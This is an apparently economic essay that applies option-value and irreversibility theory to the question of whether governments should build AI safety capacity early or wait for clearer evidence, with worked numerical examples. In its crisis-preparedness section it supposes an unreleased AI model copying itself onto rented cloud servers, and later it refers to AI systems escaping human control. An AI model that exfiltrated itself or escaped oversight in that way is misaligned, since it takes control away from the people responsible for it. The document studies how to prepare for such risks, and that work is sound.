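# Investing in AI safety capacity before the risks are clear: irreversibility, option value and lead time

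## The decision and the economics of irreversible choices

AI safety capacity is the stock of people, skills, facilities, procedures and legal powers that a society needs to detect and reduce dangers from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the money spent building it cannot be recovered, and nobody knows how large the danger is. A government can pay now for capacity that may prove unnecessary, or it can wait until the danger is clearer. Waiting saves the money if the danger turns out to be small, but it risks starting too late. Companies and charitable funders face the same choice on a smaller scale. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first in decisions about wild land and later in decisions about factories.

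*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face when AI advances faster than the evidence about it. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report recommends no policy and does not try to compare the size of the two errors. Comparing them requires a model, and the oldest suitable one comes from environmental economics.

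### What the money buys

Safety capacity consists mostly of the ability to respond to AI emergencies, the teams that test models for dangerous abilities before release, the secure facilities where those teams work, and the research groups that look for ways to make models safer. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests an emergency in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud servers. Someone has to detect this, and an agency has to take responsibility, know whom to consult, and have the legal power to get into the cloud company's systems and order a shutdown. Each of these tasks needs people who have done something like it before.

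Mengesha and colleagues list 65 capabilities that a state might need in an AI crisis, each pairing an action with a target ("contain" with "deployment", for example). They have begun rating these against four kinds of crisis scenario: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks. In the great majority of cases, they judge that a government could not field the capability in time unless it had prepared. The exceptions are mostly in biology and cyber, where existing institutions can do part of the work. The evidence is thin, because the team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and it treats the results as tentative. But the finding is unsurprising, and it means that a government cannot assume that it loses nothing by waiting.

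### Sunk costs and the usual rule

A sunk cost is spending that the spender cannot recover if it proves unnecessary. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner can sell it only to another steel company, which won't want it if demand for steel has collapsed. Office computers and trucks can be used in any industry, but they still resell for well below their price when new. Even spending on staff is partly sunk, since hiring, training and dismissing people all cost money.

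Safety capacity looks similar. A laboratory hardened against the theft of AI models has few other uses, and salaries paid to an evaluation team can't be recovered. But good evaluators can find other work, and processors can be put to other uses, so only part of the cost is sunk. The size of that part is an empirical question.

The standard way to judge such a project is by its net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits minus the expected costs of acting now, compared with never acting. To calculate it, the analyst averages benefits and costs over the possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability, and marks down, or discounts, those that arrive later. The textbook advice is to go ahead if the NPV is positive.

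Pindyck argues that this advice is wrong whenever the investor cannot undo the investment and could have made it later instead. A positive NPV shows that investing now is better than never investing, but not that it is better than investing next year, when the investor may know more. For example, a government that cannot tell today whether AI systems could escape human control may have a better idea after two more years of experiments and incidents. But the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

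### From wild land to factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. They examined when to develop a piece of wild land, and showed that if development is irreversible and better information is coming, an analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average will develop too readily. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result in the same year.

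The reason is easiest to see in the restatement by Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*. There are two periods, and an unknown θ (theta) settles how much the land will be worth in the second, wild or developed. Write B(0, θ) for the later benefit if the land is still wild and B(1, θ) for the later benefit if it is not. An owner who has left the land alone, and who will learn θ before choosing again, can expect

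E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. This owner sees the facts and then picks the better use. An owner who must choose on averages can expect only

max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The expected value of choosing after learning more is never smaller than that of making the same choice beforehand, by Jensen's inequality. Expected learning can therefore add value to leaving the land alone, but not to developing it at once, because an owner who has developed it has no choice left for the information to improve. Economists call this the irreversibility effect: expected learning favours the choice that keeps more options open.

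Fisher and Hanemann estimate the value of learning before deciding in a partly hypothetical case. It concerns a wild relative of corn, found in the Mexican state of Jalisco, from which breeders might produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of developing the plant's habitat at $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion expected from preserving it. Yet the chance to learn whether the plant is valuable is worth $0.328 billion, so the owner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

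Fisher and Hanemann prove the result under two conditions: the choice is all-or-nothing, and the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the conclusions need changing when the decision-maker can choose any level in between. Neither condition holds exactly for safety capacity, because it can be built at intermediate levels and some of what one learns about AI danger comes from having evaluators at work.

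In the wild-land problem, caution means holding back because the irreversible step is destroying something valuable, whereas for AI safety capacity the irreversible step is spending on protection, so the same mathematics gives a reason to delay that spending. But harm from AI may also be irreversible, which is a reason to spend sooner.

The second tradition treats investment as money that one cannot get back. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They started from the call option in finance, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price later. A firm that could build a factory holds a similar right, called a real option, to make, expand, delay or drop an investment later. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the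 cost of building.

Pindyck illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so its NPV is $300 and under the usual rule the firm should build. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, it has an even chance of gaining $850 next year. That chance is worth $386 today, $86 more than building now. If the firm had to choose between building now and never building, it would build now, because the NPV is positive.

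By waiting, the firm in this example loses the first year's sales. If the factory costs less than $642 to build, that loss outweighs the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build immediately. Pindyck shows that the firm could remove all the risk by selling its widgets in advance on a futures market and still do better by waiting, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Waiting helps because it lets the firm avoid a bad purchase.

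*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the same tools to decisions about AI itself. It models a firm that can deploy an AI system today, run a limited pilot, or wait for better systems. If next year's technology becomes harder to predict while the average forecast stays the same, waiting and piloting both become more valuable, but the value of deploying now does not change. The model deals with adoption and does not include danger from AI, but its logic is the same as in the widget factory example.

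### The two-period model

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a working paper published in a journal the next year, combines both traditions in a single model. Its notation is worth learning because it separates things that people tend to conflate.

The decision-maker chooses x₁ in the first of two periods and x₂ in the second, where 1 means making the investment and 0 means holding off. The investment is irreversible, so x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with any discounting included in u₂. The decision-maker learns the value of θ between the two periods.

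How good it is to hold off depends on what the decision-maker will be able to do afterwards. Traeger distinguishes one who learns θ before choosing again (marked l), one who may postpone the investment but learns nothing (p), and one who must invest now or never (n):

- Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max over x₂ of u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max over x₂ of E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]

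Investing immediately is worth V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)] to all of them, because it leaves nothing to decide later. The NPV is V(1) − Vⁿ(0).

Quasi-option value (QOV), the quantity the environmental economists had found, is the value of being able to use later information, given that the decision-maker has postponed the irreversible step. It equals Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0). Simple option value (SOV), Traeger's own term, is the value of still being able to invest later even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. It equals Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0). Neither value can be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore information and leave an option unused.

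The decision rule follows in one step. Someone who expects to learn should invest now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtract Vⁿ(0) from both sides. What remains on the left is the NPV, and what remains on the right is the sum of the two option values:

act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

SOV belongs there because a person who turns down a good project today can still take it up later, and so loses only the benefit of having it sooner.

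One of Traeger's examples shows how SOV and QOV combine. A project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its NPV is 1. Let β be the discount factor, the value today of a unit of next period's welfare. SOV is β, because the same project is available next period with the same average gain. QOV is β/2, because a decision-maker who waits has a 50% chance of learning that the payoff is 0 and saving the outlay of 1. Postponing is therefore worth 1.5β, compared with 1 for investing now. If β is 0.9, postponing is worth 1.35 and waiting is better. If β is 0.6, it is worth 0.9 and investing now is better. QOV is still 0.3 in the second case, so a positive value of learning is not enough to justify waiting.

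### Two option values that are not the same

Dixit and Pindyck measured something else. Their option value (DPOV) compares the best that a decision-maker can do when free to wait and learn with the best that the same person can do when the choice is now or never:

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

This is the value of waiting, or the gain from keeping the choice open. In the widget factory example, it is $86. The decision-maker should postpone if this value is positive and follow the ordinary NPV rule if it is zero.

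The two values are equal only in special cases, but for some years economists treated them as the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were formally equivalent and concluded that environmental economists could use the methods of option pricing. The argument is intuitive because the value of postponing and the value of learning depend on each other. But the derivation subtracts one maximum from another and cancels terms as though postponing were the best choice in both. Often it isn't, because when the NPV is positive, the best now-or-never choice is to invest. Mensink and Requate pointed out the difference between the values in 2005, and Fisher conceded the point the same year.

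*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) shows the gap with a variant of the widget factory. The factory costs 1,600, and the price of a widget will go from 200 to either 300 or 100. Building now is worth 600. Committing today to build next year, whatever happens, is worth 545. Waiting and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 773 less 600, or 173, and the quasi-option value is 773 less 545, or 227 after rounding. The Dixit-Pindyck value is about 55 lower because it subtracts the cost of a year's delay, which the firm would bear even if it learned nothing.

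Traeger gives the exact relation for every case. Write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and [z]₋ for z when z is negative and zero otherwise. Then

DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋.

The last term sets the Dixit-Pindyck value to zero when investing now is best, because nobody has to use an option to wait.

The finance paper concludes that quasi-option value (QOV) has little practical use, because on its own it gives wrong advice about exactly the projects that are hard to judge, and adding SOV to it only reproduces the Dixit-Pindyck calculation. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more direct guide to action but thinks the split between QOV and SOV is more informative about the trade-off. The split seems worth keeping for safety capacity, because people who disagree about when to invest often disagree about whether anyone will learn anything by waiting,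 and QOV is the only one of these quantities that isolates that question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The danger from advanced AI is real with probability p = 0.2. If it is real, safety capacity that is ready in time averts a loss of L = 100. The capacity costs I = 10, all of it sunk, and the units could be billions of dollars. The example ignores discounting and sets the value of never building the capacity at zero, so the value of each choice is the harm averted minus the money spent.

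Building now costs 10 for certain and averts a loss of 100 with probability 0.2, so its net present value (NPV) is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Since the NPV is positive, the government should build under the textbook rule.

The government could instead wait to build capacity until an event or finding shows that the danger is real. With probability 0.2 this warning comes, and the government spends 10 and averts a loss of 100. Otherwise it spends nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18.

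A government that could postpone but would learn nothing by waiting would base its later decision on the same averages. It would build then and get 10, the same as if it built now.

| Position of the government | Build now | Hold off for now |
|---|---|---|
| Must build now or never | 10 | 0 |
| Can postpone, learns nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Can postpone, learns whether the danger is real | 10 | 18 |

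The option values come from the right-hand column. Simple option value is 10 − 0 = 10 and quasi-option value is 18 − 10 = 8. Their sum, 18, exceeds the NPV of 10, so the government should wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is also 18 − 10 = 8. It equals the quasi-option value here because there is no discounting and no benefit is lost in the meantime, so delay itself causes no loss.

Waiting is worth 8 more because in four cases out of five the danger is not real, and a government that waited has saved its 10. The advantage of waiting is (1 − p) × I, which does not depend on the loss, L. If the loss rises from 100 to 10,000, building now is worth 1,990 and waiting is worth 1,998, which is still 8 more. If instead p rises to 0.9, so that the danger is very likely, waiting is still worth more, at 81 against 80. This result is suspicious, because it implies that the size of a catastrophe has no bearing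 on when to prepare for it.

It has no bearing because two assumptions in the example keep the 100 from ever being at risk. The first is that if the danger is real, the government gets a warning before the harm is done, and that it is never misled. The second is that building is instant. Pindyck makes the same assumption about the widget factory, where it matters little because a late factory only loses some sales. But evaluation teams and emergency powers take time to put in place, and a government that starts on them when the warning comes may not have them when the danger arrives.

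## The case for waiting until the risks are clearer

Most people who want clearer evidence before acting on AI are arguing about rules for AI companies, not about evaluation teams or secure facilities. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes their argument using the concept of a real option from finance. A regulator holds such an option because it can act now, or keep its authority in reserve and act when it knows more. Rinehart argues that when a technology is new and the law is falling behind it, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

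Rinehart counts future flexibility as part of the value of a new regulation. In option theory, the lost flexibility should be subtracted instead, because a regulator who commits to a rule gives some up. But this still supports his practical conclusion that a rule should be adopted only if it is expected to do better than break even.

A government that waits in this sense still has tools. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to consumer protection law, the power to recall products and many court cases. *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (2025), a longer version of his argument, applies it to bills in Texas and Virginia. The Texas bill would have required AI distributors to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, although companies are already subject to anti-discrimination law in finance, housing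 and education. It would also have created a council with power to issue binding rules on ethical AI. Rinehart would rather legislators start with actual harms and existing law than hand their work to a new agency.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, made a similar case to the White House in October 2025 under the name "strategic forbearance". Its main reason is that rules are hard to undo. Unlike a bad product, which customers can reject, a bad rule has the force of law, and industries grow up around it. ICLE's model for AI policy is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, in which Congress barred safety regulations for passenger craft until there had been enough flights to learn from, unless a serious incident occurred first. Adam Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cites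 the same law and asks Congress for a similar pause on new AI rules while existing law stays in force.

However, a moratorium is a strange way to preserve an option. Unless it has an escape clause like the one for spaceflight accidents, it stops the regulator from acting for a fixed period, no matter what the regulator learns. Such pauses also don't reliably end. The spaceflight ban was due to expire in 2023 but now runs to 2028, and Thierer's other precedent, a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes, became permanent in 2016. Rinehart's version fits the theory better, because the regulator keeps its powers and chooses not to use them yet.

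A person can favour waiting and still take the risks of AI seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, told interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat. He is still sceptical of regulation and thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

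### How far above break-even

Rinehart does not say how much better than break-even a rule should be. The standard answer for investments comes from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), which opens with a public project, a canal through Everglades National Park. V is the value today of everything the project would yield if undertaken today, and I is its sunk cost. The investor knows the current V, but V changes randomly over time, by a typical proportion σ (sigma) each year, called the volatility. The investor can pay I and receive V at any time, and must decide when.

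Suppose the investor waits until V reaches some threshold C. The gain will then be C − I, but it lies at an unknown date and may never come, so it is worth less today. McDonald and Siegel show that the average discount factor is (V/C)ᵇ, where b is a number greater than 1. The right to invest is therefore worth

(C − I) × (V/C)ᵇ.

A higher threshold brings a larger gain but a longer wait. The best compromise is

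C = b/(b − 1) × I.

The value of b depends on the volatility, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ (delta), which is the share of the project's value that the investor forgoes each year by not having it. For a block of flats, the payout is the rent. Pindyck gives the formula as

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent and the volatility is 20 per cent, about that of the US stock market. Then r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04, so b = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 2) = 2. The multiplier b/(b − 1) is also 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project is worth 1.5 times its cost, investing now would bring a profit of 0.5 for each unit spent, but the right to invest later is worth 0.5625.

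The more uncertain a project's future value, the more it must be worth before investing is better than waiting. At a volatility of 30 per cent it must be worth 2.8 times its cost, and at 50 per cent, 4.9 times. A higher payout rate lowers the required value, because each year of delay then forgoes more income. If the payout rate doubles to 8 per cent, with volatility back at 20 per cent, the project must be worth only 1.4 times its cost.

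Each part of the model has a rough counterpart in safety capacity:

| Symbol | For a factory | For safety capacity |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of future profits | Expected harm that the capacity would avert |
| I | Sunk cost of building | Sunk cost of staff, facilities and procedures |
| σ | Yearly swings in the factory's value | How far a year's evidence moves the estimate of V |
| δ | Profits lost through delay | Protection and knowledge lost through delay |

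In the previous section's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, capacity costs 10 and averts a loss of 100 if the danger is real. The ordinary NPV rule says to build once the probability of danger, p, passes 10 per cent. With a hurdle of twice the cost, the government should wait until p reaches 20 per cent, which is the probability used in the example. If estimates of the danger are so unstable that volatility is 50 per cent, it should wait until p is about 49 per cent. These figures are approximate at best, because the model lets V grow without limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. They do illustrate how, on the waiting view, a government could put the probability of danger at two or even five times the break-even point and still be right to hold off.

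### Why only bad news counts

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, shows where the value of waiting comes from. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, wanted to explain why business investment swings so sharply. In his model, an investor should commit now only if

cost of delay > chance that the next news makes one regret investing × size of the regret.

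Economists call this the bad news principle. Good news plays no part in the rule because an investor who has waited can still act on it. Bernanke shows that improving the best outcomes does not change the current decision, while making the bad outcomes worse or more likely favours waiting. A later paper, *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, likewise finds that changes confined to sufficiently high profits can leave the investment threshold unchanged.

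For safety capacity, the good and bad news labels are reversed. The builder regrets the spending if AI turns out to be safe, which is good news for everyone else. Waiting was worth 8 in the worked example however large the catastrophe, because a worse one adds only to the case where nobody regrets having built. A critic of waiting has to show that delay itself causes losses. In the example, the expected loss from delay would have to exceed 8 to justify building now.

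Bernanke's model also explains why waiting might be most valuable when a technology is young. He compares the investor's beliefs to an urn of black and white marbles. Each new observation adds a marble. Suppose white marbles are evidence of danger. If the urn holds one white marble and four black, the estimated danger is 20 per cent, and one more white marble raises it to 33 per cent. If it holds 20 white and 80 black, one more white marble raises the estimate only to 21 per cent. When evidence is scarce, the next observation can change the decision, so there is more reason to wait for it, assuming that new evidence keeps arriving.

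Investing early in safety capacity can prove a mistake in two ways. The danger may never come, in which case the sunk part of the cost is wasted, or it may come in a form that the capacity does not fit. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example of the second from California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An evaluation office set up to test the models that the bill covered could have been looking at the wrong ones within a year.

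Other rules have aged as badly. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The European Union's AI Act attaches certain duties to models rather than to the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, adds that the EU is delaying parts of the Act. That delay also weakens the argument that rules are irreversible, since a legislature that can postpone its rules keeps some flexibility.

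### Postponing rules and postponing capacity

Rinehart is arguing against passing bills that restrict AI. It does not follow that a government should put off hiring people who understand it.

Using a share option takes no special skill, because the exchange publishes the share price every day and the holder only has to pay the agreed sum. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of the danger from AI, so a government that plans to regulate when the time comes needs people who can tell when that is and others who can act on it. Without them, its option is worth much less, and may be worth nothing in the cases that matter most. Some safety capacity is therefore better thought of as part of what it takes to hold Rinehart's option than as a use of it.

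The advocates of waiting seem to assume that someone will study the risks in the meantime. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", and detection needs evaluators. ICLE wants agencies to observe how developers test their systems and what failures occur in practice. Thierer wants policymakers and technology experts to spend the moratorium finding out which problems deserve regulation. In the spaceflight law, their favourite precedent, Congress also postponed the rules but kept the capacity, as the Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches, oversee them and investigate accidents.

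Existing law can replace new rules more easily than it can replace capacity. A power to recall products is useful against a dangerous model only if someone in the agency can establish that the model is dangerous while a recall would still work. Mengesha and colleagues' early ratings, described in the previous section, suggest that governments could seldom improvise such abilities during a crisis.

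Winter and Bullock base their strategy on this distinction. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while they collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and recruit experts. They share much of Rinehart's worry about premature rules, but the main harm from such rules is lost innovation, whereas capacity mostly costs public money. They estimate that one reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

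They then claim more than their argument supports. They write that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5 per cent chance that a measure helps with so important a technology would justify the cost a thousand times over. This net present value argument shows that building capacity is better than never building it, which Rinehart can accept. If there is a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, Bernanke's rule gives a strong reason to wait, however large the stakes, provided that waiting is safe. The case for building early depends instead on another of their premises, that building institutions takes years and a government that starts when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

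Another objection to building regulatory capacity early is that a government may find reasons to use it. Bullock (2026) concedes that to a libertarian the strategy may look like handing the government a hammer and promising that agencies "will not start hallucinating nails". He cannot rule out abuse, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one if the public ever demands action. The objection is strongest against legal powers, such as a standing power to shut down a data centre, which are part of safety capacity but also rules that companies must plan around. Rinehart admits that a regulator's freedom to act later looks like uncertainty to companies, and Pindyck's theory implies that firms respond to uncertainty by investing less. An evaluation team with no power to stop a release creates much less uncertainty.

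The case for waiting is therefore fairly strong for a costly facility designed around one type of model, or for detailed emergency powers written for one scenario. It is weak for investing in people who can study whatever systems appear, because they remain useful if the danger changes form and some of the money is recoverable. Under Bernanke's rule, an investor should expand a divisible investment until the loss from delay equals the expected regret over the last unit. A government is presumably least likely to regret the first few evaluators it hires.

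### If the opportunity does not last

In the example so far, the investor can wait forever. This is the weakest point of the analogy with AI, because the harm may come before the government acts.

McDonald and Siegel knew that opportunities disappear. In an extension of their model, V can drop to zero without warning, with a chance λ (lambda) each year, as when a competitor brings out a better product while an innovator hesitates. The investor then has to discount the gains from waiting at r + λ instead of r. If V has no upward or downward trend, and the volatility is 20 per cent, b is the positive solution of

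0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04 + λ.

With λ at zero, b is 2 and the hurdle is twice the cost, as before. With λ at 20 per cent a year, b is 4 and the hurdle falls to 1.33 times the cost. The reduction is larger when high uncertainty had made the case for waiting look very strong. At a volatility of 50 per cent, the same λ lowers the hurdle from 4.9 to 2.0 times the cost.

A value of 20 per cent may be too high for the worked example, because the danger can arrive only if it is real. If it is real with probability 0.2, and a real danger has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any year, the overall annual chance at the start is 4 per cent. That gives a hurdle of 1.64, so the government should build once the expected benefit reaches 16.4. The example's expected benefit is 20, which was exactly at the threshold before but is clearly above it with a 4 per cent annual chance of being too late.

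The objection also has limits. However large λ becomes, the hurdle never falls below 1, the level at which the ordinary NPV rule applies. The risk of losing the opportunity can therefore remove the need for a margin above break-even, but it cannot justify building capacity whose costs exceed its expected benefits. Pindyck makes the same point about firms that cannot wait, such as one whose rival may enter a market with room for only one firm. A defender of waiting can also argue that λ is small because AI will cause visible trouble long before it causes a catastrophe, which is an empirical claim that option theory cannot settle.

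Even with this extension, the model treats a missed opportunity as a mild loss. When V drops to zero, the investor loses a possible profit but is no worse off than someone who never had the option. A government in the same position has to deal with the catastrophe and may not be able to reverse it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law does not let states cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences of this kind.

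## The case for acting early because some harm cannot be undone

Some harm is permanent. For example, once a developer has published an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. The case for waiting rests on a different kind of irreversibility, which is that nobody can get sunk money back. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that the two work in opposite directions. A policy against pollution has sunk costs, so there is something to gain by waiting until its benefits are clearer. But pollution can also do lasting damage, and preventing that damage gives early action a "sunk benefit". A cost-benefit analysis that ignores the permanence of the damage will therefore favour the policy too little, just as ignoring the sunk costs would make it favour the policy too much.

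In the wild-land problem, the owner's action is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a case in which failing to act is irreversible. Their example is a lake that receives sewage. Algae spread, the trout decline, and a less desirable fish may replace them permanently, even if the water becomes clean again. An authority that builds a treatment plant can resume polluting if it learns that the lake was safe, but if it waits and then learns that the trout have gone for good, it can do nothing. Information is therefore more useful to an authority that has already acted.

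This is closer to the choice about safety capacity than the wild-land problem is. But the asymmetry is clear only if the treatment plant is cheap, because switching it off does not recover the money spent on it.

### What decides the balance

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, combines both irreversibilities in one example. An authority can end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2 per cent of the stock decays annually. In ten years the authority will learn whether the harm per ton is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, ending emissions now prevents harm worth $2.5 billion, so the net present value is $0.5 billion. The authority could instead wait ten years and act only if the harm turns out to be $30.

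Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because the authority pays later and has only an even chance of paying at all. But ten more years of emissions do harm worth $0.824 billion. If the harm turns out to be low, the emissions never stop, which adds an expected $0.419 billion. The total harm from waiting is therefore $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $0.087 billion.

Small changes reverse the result:

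| Change to the example | Advantage of waiting, $ billion |
|---|---|
| None | 0.087 |
| 1 per cent of the pollutant decays each year | −0.162 |
| Harm per ton will be $0 or $40 | 0.506 |
| Both of these changes | 0.341 |
| The authority can recover 90 per cent of the cost | −0.098 |

When the pollutant lasts longer, acting now becomes the better choice. Greater uncertainty about the harm favours waiting, and here it outweighs the effect of slower decay. This is an example of Bernanke's bad news principle, since a wider range of possible harm increases the regret of having acted early if the harm turns out to be low. Pindyck holds the average harm fixed. If only the worst case became worse, the average would rise, which would favour acting now.

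The last row of the table is relevant to safety capacity because some of the cost of that capacity can be recovered. In Pindyck's example, the option to reverse the policy is worth nothing if the authority can recover less than 62.5 per cent of the cost, because it would never want to use it.

Whether to act early also depends on how much the first steps cost. In another version of the example, the authority can cut emissions by any amount, and each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. Waiting is better by $0.068 billion if the first ton costs $4,000, but if it costs $1,000, cutting some emissions at once is better by $0.076 billion. This is another reason to hire the first few evaluators early.

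Permanent damage is not always enough to justify acting early. Pindyck also built a model in which the authority can act at any time and the pollutant never decays. Under his main assumptions about uncertainty, the authority should still adopt the policy only if it is worth more than twice its cost. This is because adopting the policy commits society to a large sunk cost, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

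This reasoning works for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but not when all of the damage can happen during a short delay, as it might with an AI system that escapes control.

In the report's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, capacity costs 10, the danger is real with probability 0.2, and waiting is worth 8 more than building now. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a tenth of the loss occurs before the warning and is permanent. If the total loss is 100, waiting adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and is still better by 6. If the total loss is 1,000, waiting adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and building now is better by 12. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision when waiting makes some of the loss permanent.

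### What climate economists found

When researchers modelled climate change properly, they often found that society should cut emissions less now if it expects to learn more later than if it expects to learn nothing. Many economists had thought that the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry implied the opposite, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and better information is coming.

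Charles Kolstad published two of the early studies in 1996. The first that Pindyck describes has two periods, and both the gases and the equipment for reducing them are long-lived. Either the irreversibility of the emissions or that of the equipment can matter more, depending on how fast the gases decay compared with the equipment and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions. The other study used William Nordhaus's well-known model of the climate and the economy, with uncertainty about whether warming would be a "big" or a "little" problem. Only the irreversibility of the equipment mattered there, so the prospect of learning called for less effort in the near term. Warming in the model was slow enough that people could always compensate for a delay by cutting emissions slightly more later. Fisher and Narain reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

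Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming falls outside the general conditions under which economists could say whether expecting better information means society should cut emissions more or less now. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less now if it expects better information.

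An irreversible step constrains people only if they later want to undo it. In these models, they would have to want negative emissions, which seldom happens. The constraint could matter far more for AI, because a government that learns a published AI model helps people make biological weapons would strongly want to withdraw it.

The models that favour waiting also leave out catastrophes. Pindyck reports that including them can reverse the result, but only if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on how much people pollute. Clarke and Reed (1994) found that people should pollute more if the yearly chance of collapse is the same whatever they do, since they may not live to suffer the harm, but less if the chance rises steeply with accumulated pollution. Tsur and Zemel (1996) assumed that disaster strikes at some unknown level of pollution and found that society should be very cautious.

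A high probability of catastrophe is therefore a reason to build AI safety capacity early only if that capacity would make the catastrophe less likely or less severe. Pindyck also warns that these studies mostly assume their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence, and the same is true of much work on AI risk.

### When expected learning justifies precaution

Larry Epstein worked out the general condition in 1980. It depends on the shape of the curve that plots the value of an early step against the probability of danger. Better information spreads beliefs out, towards 0 or 1. If the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, this spreading lowers the average value of the early step, so people who expect to learn should do less now. If the curve is convex, they should do more. If it is neither, the condition gives no answer, which is the case Ulph and Ulph found.

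In the worked example, the value of having already built the capacity is a concave function of p. If p is below 10 per cent when the government decides again, it would not build the capacity then, so already having it is worth 100p. Above 10 per cent, the government would build it anyway, so building early saves only the later cost of 10. At p = 0.2, building early is therefore worth 10, the same as its cost. If the government will learn the truth before it decides again, its belief will move to 1 with probability 0.2 and to 0 otherwise, and the average value of building early falls to 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is 8 less than the cost, and that difference equals the value of waiting found earlier.

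The curve has the opposite shape if it will be too late to build capacity once the information arrives. Only a government that has already built capacity will then have a decision to make, which is whether to keep paying the running costs, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to build early. The direction of the irreversibility effect for safety capacity therefore depends on lead time, the subject of the next section.

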